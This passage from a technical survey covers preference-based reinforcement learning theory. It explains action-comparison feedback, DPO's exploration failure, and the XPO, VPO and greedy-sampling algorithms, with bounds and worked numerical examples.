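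For tasks with T steps, AURORAE runs T copies of AURORA, one per step. At each step, that step's copy proposes two actions for the current state and decides whether to ask the expert to compare them, and the learner takes one of the two at random. The states each copy receives depend on what the earlier copies have learned so far, but AURORA's bounds still apply because they hold for any sequence of states, even one chosen by an adversary.

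### How many mistakes and how many questions

Regret here is the expert's total reward minus the learner's, summed over N episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ T × min{√(ANβ), A²β²d/Δ} − total advantage,

number of questions ≤ T × min{N, A³β³d²/Δ²}.

The gap, Δ, is the smallest difference in long-run value between the best and second-best actions across all states. If a wrong action is still a candidate, some remaining function ranks it at least as high as the best action, although its true value is at least Δ lower. The width is therefore at least Δ whenever AURORA queries the expert. The algorithm doesn't need Δ as an input.

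The eluder dimension, d, limits how often such a width can occur. It is the length of the longest sequence of questions in which no answer follows, to within a given accuracy, from the answers before it. If preferences depend on two weights, a few questions determine both weights and hence nearly all other answers. For a lookup table with separate entries for every state, answers in one state don't help predict answers in another, so d grows with the number of states. Sekhari and colleagues list linear functions, generalised linear models and some kernel methods as classes where d is small, but they don't include neural networks.

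With a clear gap and a small d, regret and the number of questions both eventually grow only logarithmically with N. Otherwise the first terms in the bounds apply, and average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√N. Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can have a much better dependence on N or Δ, but a better dependence on A may be possible.

These results describe growth rates. For a single-step problem with three actions, logistic choices and 95% confidence, the worst-case bound computed with the proof's constants exceeds the largest possible regret until N is over 200 million.

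The last term in the regret bound is how much better the best action is than the expert's own, summed over the states the learner visits. For the driver who brakes needlessly at 20 bends, it is 2 per episode, so the learner's regret eventually becomes negative. An expert may therefore recognise a better action when the learner proposes it, even if the expert never chooses it while driving. DAgger cannot use this ability because its expert only names actions.

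The gap Δ is zero when the best actions tie. On a straight road, for example, several steering angles may be equally good, and the learner may keep querying the expert about which is better even though the answer doesn't matter. Sekhari and colleagues extend the bounds to this case by counting the rounds in which the gap is below some threshold. If the gap is that small in most states, the bound on queries is no better than querying the expert every round.

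### Why the learner does not have to plan

A learner with a learned reward for single steps still has to plan, and planning may exploit the reward's errors. AURORAE skips planning. By the performance-difference lemma, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert is a sum of differences in Q at the states the learner visits, and the expert compares actions by these same differences. Choosing the better action in each state is enough to match the expert because Q already includes the effect on later states.

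Two papers use the same idea but assume that the optimal policy, rather than the expert's own, finishes the episode. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers comparisons of single actions as well as trajectories. For single actions, its algorithm estimates each action's advantage (its long-run value minus the value of the state) and outputs the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm chooses all the comparisons before collecting any labels, so many people can label in parallel. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same preference model to fixed datasets. Under this model, the best action in every comparison belongs to an optimal policy, but the labeller has to know how optimal play would continue.

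Planning with learned long-run values is possible but needs care. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantage function of any policy μ works as a reward for single steps. By the performance-difference lemma, a policy's total advantage over an episode equals its total reward minus μ's, so the same policy maximises both. Maximising total advantage is stronger than choosing the best action in each state, because it can find shortcuts that need several unusual steps.

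Using Q itself as the step reward can fail. Suppose one route ends after a single step with a reward of 1, and another takes two steps and ends with a reward of 0.6. On the longer route Q is 0.6 at both steps, which adds up to 1.2, so a planner that sums Q picks the worse route. Jia and colleagues construct a problem where this mistake loses at least a third of a unit of reward.

Comparisons within a state don't distinguish Q from the advantage, since the two differ only by a constant for each state. This doesn't affect AURORAE, which only ranks actions within a state. Before planning with the fitted values, a developer has to shift them so that their average under μ is zero in every state, which requires knowing how often μ takes each action.

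### What the expert has to judge

Suppose the kart approaches a bend with ten steps left, and the reward is the distance covered. Accelerating earns 1 now and braking earns 0.4. A kart that gets through the bend earns 0.9 in each of the remaining nine steps, or 8.1 in total, and one that falls off earns nothing more. The kart will get through if it brakes now, but if it accelerates, the outcome depends on who is driving.

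| What the judge considers | Accelerate | Brake | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at this step only | 1.0 | 0.4 | Accelerate |
| Total, with an expert who survives half the time | 5.05 | 8.5 | Brake |
| Total, with an expert who always survives | 9.1 | 8.5 | Accelerate |
| Total, with a learner who survives one time in ten | 1.81 | 8.5 | Brake |

A person who judges actions by immediate reward gives the opposite label from one who considers the total under the first expert. If all the labels follow immediate reward, AURORAE learns to accelerate, and the loss is 3.45 at each such bend by the first expert's standard. The preference functions may fit the labels perfectly, so the training loss would not reveal the error. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a related condition for the step rewards used to train language-model agents. If the long-run totals of the step rewards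 rank two actions in the opposite order from the final outcome, a policy that maximises the step rewards chooses the wrong action. If the totals are equal for a good and a bad action, the policy may choose either.

The third row shows the narrow-road problem again. The excellent driver's answer is correct for that driver but disastrous for a learner who can't control the kart at speed. The expert could avoid this by judging each action by how the learner would continue after it, but would then have to predict the behaviour of a policy that changes every round.

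AggreVaTe avoids these judgements because the expert drives to the end and the program records the result. AURORAE saves that driving time by having the expert imagine the result instead. Its guarantee assumes that the expert's imagined results are correct on average and always based on the same continuation.

### The other assumptions

The set of actions has to be finite and include a good one. AURORA starts with every action as a candidate, so it would eventually propose +0.4 at the right-hand bend where the policy suggested only −0.8 and −0.3. But its bound on questions contains the factor A³, which is 10¹⁵ for a language model with 100,000 possible next tokens. Rounding steering to a few values keeps A small, but a coarse grid may leave out the angle needed. On a fine grid, neighbouring angles have almost the same value, which makes Δ small.

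The class of preference functions must contain the expert's true one. If it doesn't, AURORA may discard every function that ranks the right action highest. If a single wrong candidate remains, AURORA stops querying the expert, which saves the expert's time but means its repeated mistakes go uncorrected. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows labels to depart from the ideal model by a limited total amount, but its labels compare whole trajectories rather than single actions.

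The expert's preferences also have to be transitive, since otherwise there may be no best action. They are transitive if the expert's answers reflect Q under one fixed continuation, but may not be if the expert switches between speed, safety and style from one pair to the next.

Recoverability still limits the scale of the rewards. The preference functions take values between −1 and 1, so no single action may change the expert's total reward by more than 1. On a cliff road with T = 100, this requires dividing all rewards by about 100. A gap of 0.1 then becomes 0.001, and the 1/Δ² term in the number of questions grows by a factor of 10,000.

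Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations to future work. Tracking every function consistent with the data is hard for large function classes, and keeping a separate copy for each step is unwieldy when T is 1000.

### Computing long-run values for reasoning steps

For some tasks, a program can estimate the long-run value of a step instead of a person. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) does this for mathematics problems, where the state is the solution so far and an action is the next line. A second model, called the prover, completes the solution many times starting just before a line and just after it, and a program checks the final answers. The line's score is the change in the prover's success rate, which is the line's advantage under the prover.

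The prover plays the role of AggreVaTe's expert, and it can also be too good. If it can solve the problem from anywhere, useful and useless lines both score about zero. The same happens if the prover is so weak that it fails from everywhere. One way to get a suitable prover is to give the model being trained K tries and keep a correct answer if there is one. Suppose the model's chance of success on a single try is 0.1 after one line and 0.3 after another.

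| Attempts K | Success after first line | Success after second line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The prover's chances of success differ most between the lines when it gets four attempts (K = 4). At K = 32, the difference is so small that a person comparing the lines by those chances would answer almost at random. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly as one over the squared difference, so K = 32 would require about 150 times as many as K = 4.

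Setlur and colleagues also find that provers weaker than the model in training can improve it. They add the prover's advantage to the ordinary reward for a correct answer, because imitating the prover alone would limit how far the model could surpass it. In experiments with models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with these scores improved accuracy by more than 6% over using a reward model for final answers, and was five to six times as sample-efficient. These results support scoring steps by their long-run value during training, but the values came from checked answers, so the experiments don't show whether people can judge them.

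### Comparing whole trajectories

A labeller who compares two complete laps doesn't need to imagine how anyone would continue, because both results are visible. But if one lap has a mistake at the third bend and the other at the seventh, a single preference doesn't show which actions caused the difference. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) notes that comparing actions avoids this credit assignment problem.

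Comparing actions also reduces κ, which grows as the logistic curve flattens. If rewards reach 1 per step and T = 20, two trajectories can differ by 20 in total reward, and κ is about 485 million. If one action changes the total by at most 2 under the continuation, κ is 9.5. The label bounds in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* grow with κ², so when the expert compares actions, the number of labels depends exponentially on recoverability rather than on the total reward.

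Trajectory labels can still contain enough information about individual steps. Jia and colleagues consider fixed datasets with only a total reward for each trajectory and fit step rewards that add up to the totals. The error in a policy's estimated value is at most of order T^(3/2) × √(C ln|R|/n), where n is the number of trajectories, |R| the number of reward functions in the class, and C the coverage coefficient for state–action pairs. C can be far smaller than the coefficient for whole trajectories. If the data were collected by picking one of two actions at random in each of 20 steps, and the policy being evaluated always picks the first, the coefficient is 2 for each step but about a million for the trajectory.

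The result carries over to comparisons of trajectories, but the exponential dependence on the reward range remains. The result also helps little when a language model's state is the full text so far, because the last state then contains the whole trajectory and the two coefficients are essentially the same. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves separate guarantees for online learning, where the learner chooses which trajectories to run.

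## Impossibility results for preference queries, and algorithms that explore

When labellers compare whole responses, the guarantee for the aggregated loop depends on an exploration distribution that covers a good policy. Impossibility results show that without such a distribution, a reward model with a tiny error can lead to a bad policy, and a learner that relies on its own randomness to explore can need exponentially many comparisons. Algorithms that deliberately try responses with uncertain rewards need far fewer comparisons in such cases, but they can be computationally intractable.

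### A better response that never comes up

The first result concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. If a policy maximises the average of a reward r minus β times its KL from the reference policy, then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

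r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO uses the first term as the reward and picks the policy with the lowest log loss on the comparisons. Each policy then defines a reward model for which it is already optimal, so there is no planning error. In online DPO, the current policy produces both responses in each new pair, and the learner refits on all the pairs so far.

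In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with one prompt and two responses. The common response has a reward of 0.5 and the rare one a reward of 1, but the reference policy gives the rare one a probability of only e^(−1/(8β)). The policy class contains two policies: the reference policy and the best policy under the KL penalty, which nearly always gives the rare response. The learner starts at the reference policy, so for small β nearly every pair it samples contains the common response twice. Both policies have a log loss of ln 2 on such a pair, so they fit these pairs equally well and the learner can stay at the reference policy.

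The table shows how many rounds can pass with a chance of about 37% that the rare response never comes up.

| β | Probability of the rare response | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.00000000001 | 36 billion |

At β = 0.01, switching to the rare response would raise the reward by 0.5 and add a KL penalty of 0.125, so the learner gives up 0.375 in every round.

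The argument covers online DPO, its large-batch variant, and DPO on a fixed dataset from the reference policy. On-policy data, DAgger's remedy, does not help because the policy hardly ever produces the response that matters. The result does not cover learners that get some responses from other sources. The construction also relies on the learner breaking the tie in favour of the reference policy. A learner that broke it the other way would find the rare response in the second round.

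### Labels and samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count separately the labels a learner needs and the responses it has to sample. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so they assume the learner can find a response only by sampling it, from the reference policy or from another policy in its class.

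In their construction, one prompt has a single hidden response with a high reward, which the reference policy rarely produces. Each policy in the class has d adjustable weights, and it is unlikely to produce the hidden response unless its weights point in nearly the right direction. The learner can search for that direction, which takes a number of samples exponential in d. Or it can sample from the reference policy until the hidden response turns up, which takes about C samples, where C is the best policy's coverage coefficient. Any method needs samples on the order of the smallest of

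e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)) and C,

unless it collects labels numbering at least an eighth of all possible responses. With β = 0.05 and d = 8000, the first two quantities are both about 22,000. With β = 0.02 and d = 125,000, they are 72 billion.

This limit applies to every learner that finds responses by sampling, including those that explore deliberately. It is a limit on computation, so a learner may still need few labels. The labels in the theorem are numerical rewards, which normally give a learner more information than comparisons do, so comparisons should not make the task easier. The limit does not apply if a person writes down the hidden response.

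### Low error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that fit a reward model to a fixed data distribution and then optimise it. If the distribution gives every outcome some probability, a small enough error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error, however small, there are distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error even though a policy that is optimal for the model has high regret, here meaning lost reward.

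A reward model can have low average error and still rate a bad response highest. Suppose 1000 responses to a prompt are equally bad. Any data distribution gives at least one of them a probability of 0.001 or less. If a reward model rates that response highest but is right about everything else, its average error under that distribution is at most 0.001 times its error on that one response.

A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose a bad response has a true reward of 0 and a probability of one in a million under both the data and the reference policy, while all other responses have a reward of 1. A reward model that gives the bad response 10 and scores the others correctly has an average error of 0.00001. With β = 0.1, always giving the bad response raises the learned reward by 9 and incurs a penalty of only 1.4, so the optimised policy gives it almost every time.

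A developer therefore can't certify a policy by testing its reward model on held-out data from the old distribution. The result doesn't rule out the aggregated loop, which corrects overrated responses, but the two-response problem is harder for that loop because the rare response is underrated.

### Optimism and the XPO algorithm

Optimism is a standard remedy in reinforcement learning that replaces undetectable errors with ones the loop can detect. Among the reward models that fit the data reasonably well, the learner picks one that predicts a high reward for its best policy, and then follows that policy. The policy does well if the prediction is right; otherwise it produces an overrated response, and the labels correct the model.

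XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, does this by adding one term to DPO's loss. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and a second response, ỹ, from the reference policy.
2. Ask the labeller which is better, and add the comparison to all the earlier ones.
3. As the next policy, choose the one in the class that minimises

α × (sum of ln π(ỹ|x) over all rounds so far) + (DPO's log loss on all comparisons so far).

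The first term is the bonus, and α sets its strength. It favours policies that make the reference policy's responses less likely. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, show how this amounts to optimism in their derivation of a closely related algorithm, VPO. Substituting the formula for r into the KL-penalised objective shows that a policy's value under its own reward model is the average of β ln Z(x) over prompts. Comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined, so one can set it to make the reference policy's average reward zero. Averaging the formula over the reference policy's responses then gives

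predicted value of the best policy = −β × average of ln(π(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x)).

Since π_ref stays fixed, lowering ln π(ỹ|x) is the same as raising the value that the reward model predicts for its best policy.

In the two-response problem with β = 0.01, the best policy gives the common response a probability of about e^(−37.5). After one comparison of the common response with itself, the log losses are equal, but the bonus term is −37.5α for the best policy and almost 0 for the reference policy. XPO therefore switches to the best policy in the second round, for any positive α. From then on, the labeller mostly compares the rare response with the common one and prefers the rare one 62% of the time, which supports the switch.

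If α is too large, however, the learner ignores the labels. Suppose the rare response is worse by 0.5, and the class also contains the policy that is best in that case. The policy that gives the rare response now has a log loss about 0.12 higher per comparison, but it also gets a bonus of 37.5α per comparison. With α = 0.01, the bonus is 0.375, so the learner never switches back. With α = 0.001, the bonus is only 0.04, which is too small to offset the higher loss, so the learner does switch back. In XPO's theorem, α shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

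### Why the bonus replaces an exploration distribution

The earlier bound for learned reward models included the model's errors on the comparator's responses, and the exploration distribution was there to keep those errors small. Cen and colleagues split the gap differently. If r_n is the reward model in round n, π_n its best policy and r* the true reward, then

gap = [best value under r* − best value under r_n] + [value of π_n under r_n − value of π_n under r*].

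If r_n is optimistic, the first bracket is zero or negative. Otherwise it is at most 1/α times the amount by which r*'s log loss exceeds r_n's, because the learner chose r_n over r*. The second bracket is the model's error on the current policy's responses, which get new labels every round. Neither bracket involves the model's errors on the comparator's responses, so no data source has to cover those responses.

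The learner chooses π_n before receiving its labels, so the proof must also limit how often a new policy can produce responses unlike any seen before. XPO's theorem does this with the coverability coefficient, C_Π, which is the smallest coverage coefficient that any single distribution can achieve for all policies in the class. The learner doesn't need to know that distribution. In the two-response problem, a distribution that gives each response a probability of 1/2 achieves a coefficient of at most 2, whereas the best policy's coefficient relative to the reference policy is about 270,000 at β = 0.01.

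If total rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best policy that XPO finds in N rounds has a shortfall of at most order

(V + R) × e^(2R) × √(C_Π × ln(|Π|N/δ) × ln²N / N),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V is the largest size of β ln(π/π_ref). Nothing in this bound has to grow exponentially as β shrinks. In one respect the conditions are stricter than before, because the class must contain the best KL-penalised policy, whereas the earlier bound allowed misspecification.

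The reference policy still supplies ỹ, but only as a fixed point of comparison, so another fixed source would also work. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can make exploration fail even when the reference policy has good coverage.

VPO does draw both responses from the current policy. For rewards that are linear in d weights, its total shortfall over N rounds grows as √(dN), multiplied by a factor of e^(2B + B/β), where B limits the size of the weight vector. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 160,000. Because the factor grows exponentially in 1/β, the theorem doesn't show that VPO avoids the exponential number of rounds that online DPO can need.

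### Trajectories with unknown dynamics

XPO's theorem covers tasks with several steps, but only if transitions are deterministic. *Dueling RL* (Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, 2023) allows random transitions. A labeller compares two trajectories, and the preference probability depends on the difference in their scores, which are linear in d known features. The learner's regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and is polynomial in d, T and the number of states. The features can describe a trajectory as a whole, so its score need not be a sum of per-step rewards.

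*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning. It places an interface between the labeller and any standard algorithm that tolerates small errors in rewards. The interface keeps one trajectory as a reference. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether all reward functions consistent with the data give roughly the same difference in reward between the new trajectory and the reference. If so, it returns that difference. Otherwise, it asks the labeller to compare the two trajectories many times and converts the new trajectory's win rate into a reward difference, so that a win rate of 0.73 becomes a difference of 1.

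The check resembles AURORA's, and the eluder dimension again limits how often it leads to a query. The standard algorithm handles exploration and needs about as many episodes as it would with slightly inaccurate rewards. The repeated comparisons have to be independent, but one person asked the same question many times will probably repeat the first answer. For preferences that no reward function can explain, such as cycles, Wang, Liu and Jin use algorithms for two-player games to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

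### Large differences in reward

The number of comparisons in XPO's bound grows with e^(4R), which is about 55 for R = 1 and about 500 million for R = 5. It grows this fast because the logistic curve flattens at its ends, which also made κ large in the earlier bound. Xie and colleagues describe this growth as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. However, Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO algorithm, which periodically replaces the policy that supplies the second response, needs a number of comparisons that is only polynomial in R.

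SE-POPO also uses a bonus that rises with the best policy's predicted chance of beating the current opponent, whereas XPO's rises with that policy's predicted reward. Suppose two reward models fit the data equally well, and their best policies beat the opponent by 5 and 10 in predicted reward. A reward-based bonus favours the second model by 5. The predicted win rates are 0.9933 and 0.99995, so a preference-based bonus barely distinguishes the models, though it has more effect when a win is less certain.

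An inner algorithm, POPO, trains a policy against each opponent, and that policy becomes the next opponent. The proof bounds the loss in win rate, which converts into a bound on the loss in reward without becoming much looser only while the reward of responses is at most 1 above the opponent's. If a policy often exceeds this margin, it becomes a stronger opponent for the next round, which makes later comparisons informative again. XPO draws its second responses from a fixed source, so its labels become less informative as the policy improves.

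### Whether the bonuses explore

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* argues that the usual optimistic bonus does not produce exploration. This bonus favours reward models whose best policy has a high KL-penalised value. The paper proves that, with a KL penalty, fitting the reward model with the bonus leads to the same policies as fitting it without.

The disagreement with VPO arises from the undetermined constant. If β ln(π/π_ref) is taken as the reward, the average reward and the KL penalty cancel, so every policy's value under its own reward model is zero and the bonus cannot break a tie. Cen and colleagues instead fix the constant by requiring a calibration policy to have an average reward of zero. If the reference policy is the calibration policy in the two-response problem, the predicted value is 0 for the reference policy and 0.375 for the best one, so the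 bonus does break the tie. The impossibility proof doesn't include this requirement, so it does not apply to VPO as originally defined. The paper that gives the proof treats the bonuses that XPO and VPO use in practice as special cases of its corrected version.

The criticism is stronger for penalties other than KL. With forward KL or the Hellinger distance, the uncorrected bonus pulls the policy towards the reference policy, whereas exploration requires moving away from it.

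The proposed correction is based on a test. A bonus counts as optimistic if it pushes a response's probability upwards more strongly the less often the learner has sampled that response. In practice, the reference policy's probabilities stand in for the sampling frequencies. One bonus that passes the test is

−(average of π(ỹ|x) over responses ỹ from the reference policy).

It pushes each response's probability down in proportion to how common the response is under the reference policy.

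This test measures rarity, which is only a rough guide to uncertainty. Once labellers have compared a rare response hundreds of times, its reward is no longer very uncertain, but a bonus tied to the reference policy still favours it. The theorem shows which bonuses pass the test but does not bound the number of labels they need.

In experiments with Llama-3-8B, with a reward model as the labeller, three versions of the corrected bonus won 74.3% to 75.0% of comparisons with the base model. DPO without a bonus won 73.1%, XPO 72.4% and VPO 71.6%. The variety of word sequences in the responses hardly changed. The gains were larger when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 12,000 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts, with a program checking the answers. Models trained with the corrected bonus solved 28% to 29% of AIME 2025 competition problems within 16 attempts, compared with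 23% for DPO. Every training pair contained a correct answer, so correct answers were uncommon but far less rare than the best response in the two-response problem.

### What exploration costs

Adding XPO's bonus takes one line of code, but finding the policy that minimises the new objective can be hard. Even if log probabilities are linear in the policy's weights, up to normalisation, the bonus makes the objective non-convex. Foster and colleagues call a method proper if every response it submits for labelling is sampled from a policy in its class. They prove that no proper method for these log-linear policies can be efficient in both labels and running time, assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

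The construction encodes a logic problem in the responses. A policy almost always gives a useless response unless its weights represent an assignment that satisfies a large share of the problem's clauses, and finding such an assignment is computationally hard. Methods that explore only by changing the training loss are proper, so the result applies to them whatever exploration bonus they use.

Their alternative, SpannerSampling, is not proper and uses extra sampling instead of a bonus. Its first phase draws many pairs from the reference policy but requests a label only when a pair's features differ in a direction that earlier labels don't cover. The number of such directions is limited, so the number of labels stays bounded however many pairs it draws.

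In the second phase, the method refits the reward model every round. To produce a response, it samples repeatedly from the reference policy and accepts samples with a higher predicted reward more often, ignoring predictions in directions that are still uncertain. Each response takes about C samples, even after training. The method uses numerical rewards but extends to comparisons.

The table compares the main terms for a shortfall of g, leaving out logarithmic factors and some smaller terms.

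| Method | Labels | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | e^(4R) × C_Π/g² | A non-convex fit each round |
| VPO | e^(4B + 2B/β) × d/g² | A non-convex fit each round |
| SpannerSampling, for g ≤ β | R²d²/(βg) | C × (R/β)² × labels² samples |

The factor C can be very large for long responses. If the best policy also has a simple form token by token, a related algorithm depends instead on the coverage coefficient for single tokens, which can be exponentially smaller than C. Foster and colleagues present this algorithm as a proof of concept, and they report no language-model experiments for it or for SpannerSampling.

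Developers have tested the methods with bonuses on language models, usually with other models as labellers. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds. The model trained with XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, while the model trained by the same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3 and 24.9. Separate runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these gains may be noise. The experiment also set the bonus to zero in the last round and drew both responses from the current policy, which is the sampling rule that can fail in theory.

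VPO did better than online DPO in direct comparisons of summaries by a small PaLM 2 model, with another PaLM 2 model as labeller. On Zephyr-7B, VPO led DPO by 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 after one round, but both scored 22.2 after three. Chen and colleagues report that SE-POPO outperformed methods with and without exploration on all their benchmarks.

The XPO runs used β = 0.1. The proof that online DPO fails in the two-response problem requires β to be below 0.087, and at β = 0.05 it guarantees only about six wasted rounds. These values are not directly comparable, because language-model rewards are on a different scale. Still, exploration would bring only small gains if the reference policy already produced good responses fairly often.

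## Proofs that on-policy comparisons suffice near a reference policy

A learner that explores only through its own randomness fails when the best response is one it hardly ever produces. A KL penalty keeps the optimal policy within a known distance of the reference policy, so the reference policy's responses already cover it to some degree. The learner may then need neither an exploration bonus nor a separate exploration distribution. The guarantees weaken very quickly as the penalty gets lighter. They are also relative to the optimal policy under the penalty, which may earn much less reward than the best policy overall.

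### How far a penalised policy can move

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* sets the penalty weight β to 1/η, so a large η means a light penalty, and assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In this notation, the optimal penalised policy for a reward function f is

π_f(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(ηf(x, y)) / Z(x).

Since f is between 0 and 1, the factor e^(ηf) is between 1 and e^η. Z(x) is the average of this factor over the reference policy's responses, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

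e^(−η) ≤ π_f(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^η.

This holds for the true reward function and for every estimate of it with values between 0 and 1. The coverage coefficient of each such policy relative to the reference policy is therefore at most e^η, and the probabilities that any two of these policies assign to the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η).

Suppose the reference policy gives response A with probability 0.99 and response B with probability 0.01, and their rewards are 0 and 1.

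| η | β | Limit on the ratio, e^η | Optimal probability of B | Actual ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.027 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 148 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.996 | 99.6 |

At η = 1, coverage is excellent because the optimal policy has barely moved from the reference policy. At η = 10, the optimal policy nearly always gives the better response. The limit is then far above the actual ratio, which can't exceed 1/0.01 = 100.

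### Global and local coverage

The limit on the ratio applies only to policies of exactly this form with bounded rewards. DPO's implicit rewards have no such bound, and Song and colleagues study the consequences. They distinguish global coverage, where the reference policy covers every policy with a coefficient of at most C_glo, from local coverage, where it must cover only policies within a given KL divergence of itself.

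DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two equally good responses a probability of 0.5 and never gives a third, and β = 0.1. Another policy gives the first two responses a probability of 0.452 each and the third 0.095. Its implicit reward under DPO, β ln(π/π_ref), is only 0.01 too low for each of the first two. These errors are equal, so the log loss is the same as for the reference policy. But the KL from the reference policy is infinite, and nothing in DPO's training data lowers the third response's probability.

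Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model avoids this because it computes the penalty on the policy's own samples. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most 2R. The policy that maximises the penalised objective under the learned rewards therefore has a KL from the reference policy of at most 2R/β. Let ε be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, and C_loc the coverage coefficient for policies within that KL. If training finds the maximising policy, that policy's shortfall is at most of order C_loc√ε, compared with C_glo√ε for DPO. C_loc is never larger than C_glo, but it can still be very large.

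Song and colleagues analyse methods that fit the reward model once, to a fixed preference dataset. The "online" data in the paper's title are new responses sampled only to train the policy, and no labeller sees them. Song and colleagues leave collecting new preference labels to future work. Their result therefore supports computing the penalty on on-policy data, but it doesn't address DAgger's remedy of correcting the learned model on data from the current policy.

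On-policy samples can help even without labels. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled on-policy samples to DPO's loss on fixed comparisons. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, averaged over three random seeds, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL from 69 to 49. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and the KL fell from 45 to 27.

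### Greedy sampling

The algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* does collect new labels. Each round has four steps:

1. For a new prompt, draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask the labeller which is better.
3. Fit the reward model to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Use the optimal penalised policy for the fitted model as the next policy.

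This is the aggregated loop for learned reward models, with the reference policy as the exploration distribution and no planning error. The method is greedy, meaning it uses the fitted rewards without a bonus for uncertain responses.

Suppose the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model and one of M candidate reward functions is correct. Regret here is the total shortfall from the best penalised value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over N rounds is at most of order

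e^η × d × ln(MN/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension, which also appears in AURORA's bounds. If d stays fixed, the average regret falls almost as fast as 1/N, whereas XPO's guarantee falls roughly as 1/√N.

The theorem treats η as a constant, so the factor e^η understates the dependence on the penalty. The factor in the full proof is 4ηe^(2η+1). The paper also proves a guarantee for a fixed dataset. The last column of the table shows this guarantee for comparisons in which both responses come from the reference policy, with 1000 candidate reward functions and 95% confidence.

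| η | e^η | Full factor, 4ηe^(2η+1) | Fixed comparisons for a shortfall of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 53 billion | 8 trillion |

The guarantee is practical at η = 1, but useless as a labelling budget at η = 10. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, η would be between 10 and 100, and a wider range of rewards would make the factor larger.

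#### Why the regret is logarithmic

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) analyses the same algorithm and removes the eluder dimension from the bound. Its short proof gives a bound of order ηe^(2η) × ln N × ln(MN/δ).

The argument relies on the penalised objective being flat near its maximum. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and η = 1. A reward model that overrates one of them by 0.1 raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.525, which lowers the objective by 0.00125. If the error doubles to 0.2, the shortfall quadruples to 0.005. Without a penalty, the learner would always give the response with the higher score, so an error of 0.1 could lose almost 0.1 in reward. In general, the shortfall in the penalised objective is at most η times the mean squared error in rewards under a policy that is optimal for some mixture of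 the true and fitted rewards.

The next step bounds that error using maximum likelihood, which keeps the squared error, summed over the policies of all earlier rounds, to at most order ln(MN/δ). In round n, the average squared error over the n − 1 earlier rounds is therefore at most of order ln(MN/δ)/(n − 1). Every policy is optimal for some reward function between 0 and 1, so moving from the earlier policies to the one in the shortfall bound multiplies the squared error by at most e^(2η). Summing 1/(n − 1) over N rounds gives about ln N. With comparisons, the error is in the difference in reward between a response and one from the reference policy, so the constant that labels leave undetermined cancels.

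This works because the ratio is bounded, and the learner's own samples have no special role. Comparisons between two responses from the reference policy would work almost as well, so a fixed dataset has a similar guarantee. The argument shows that greedy on-policy sampling is good enough under a strong penalty, but it doesn't show that on-policy data are better.

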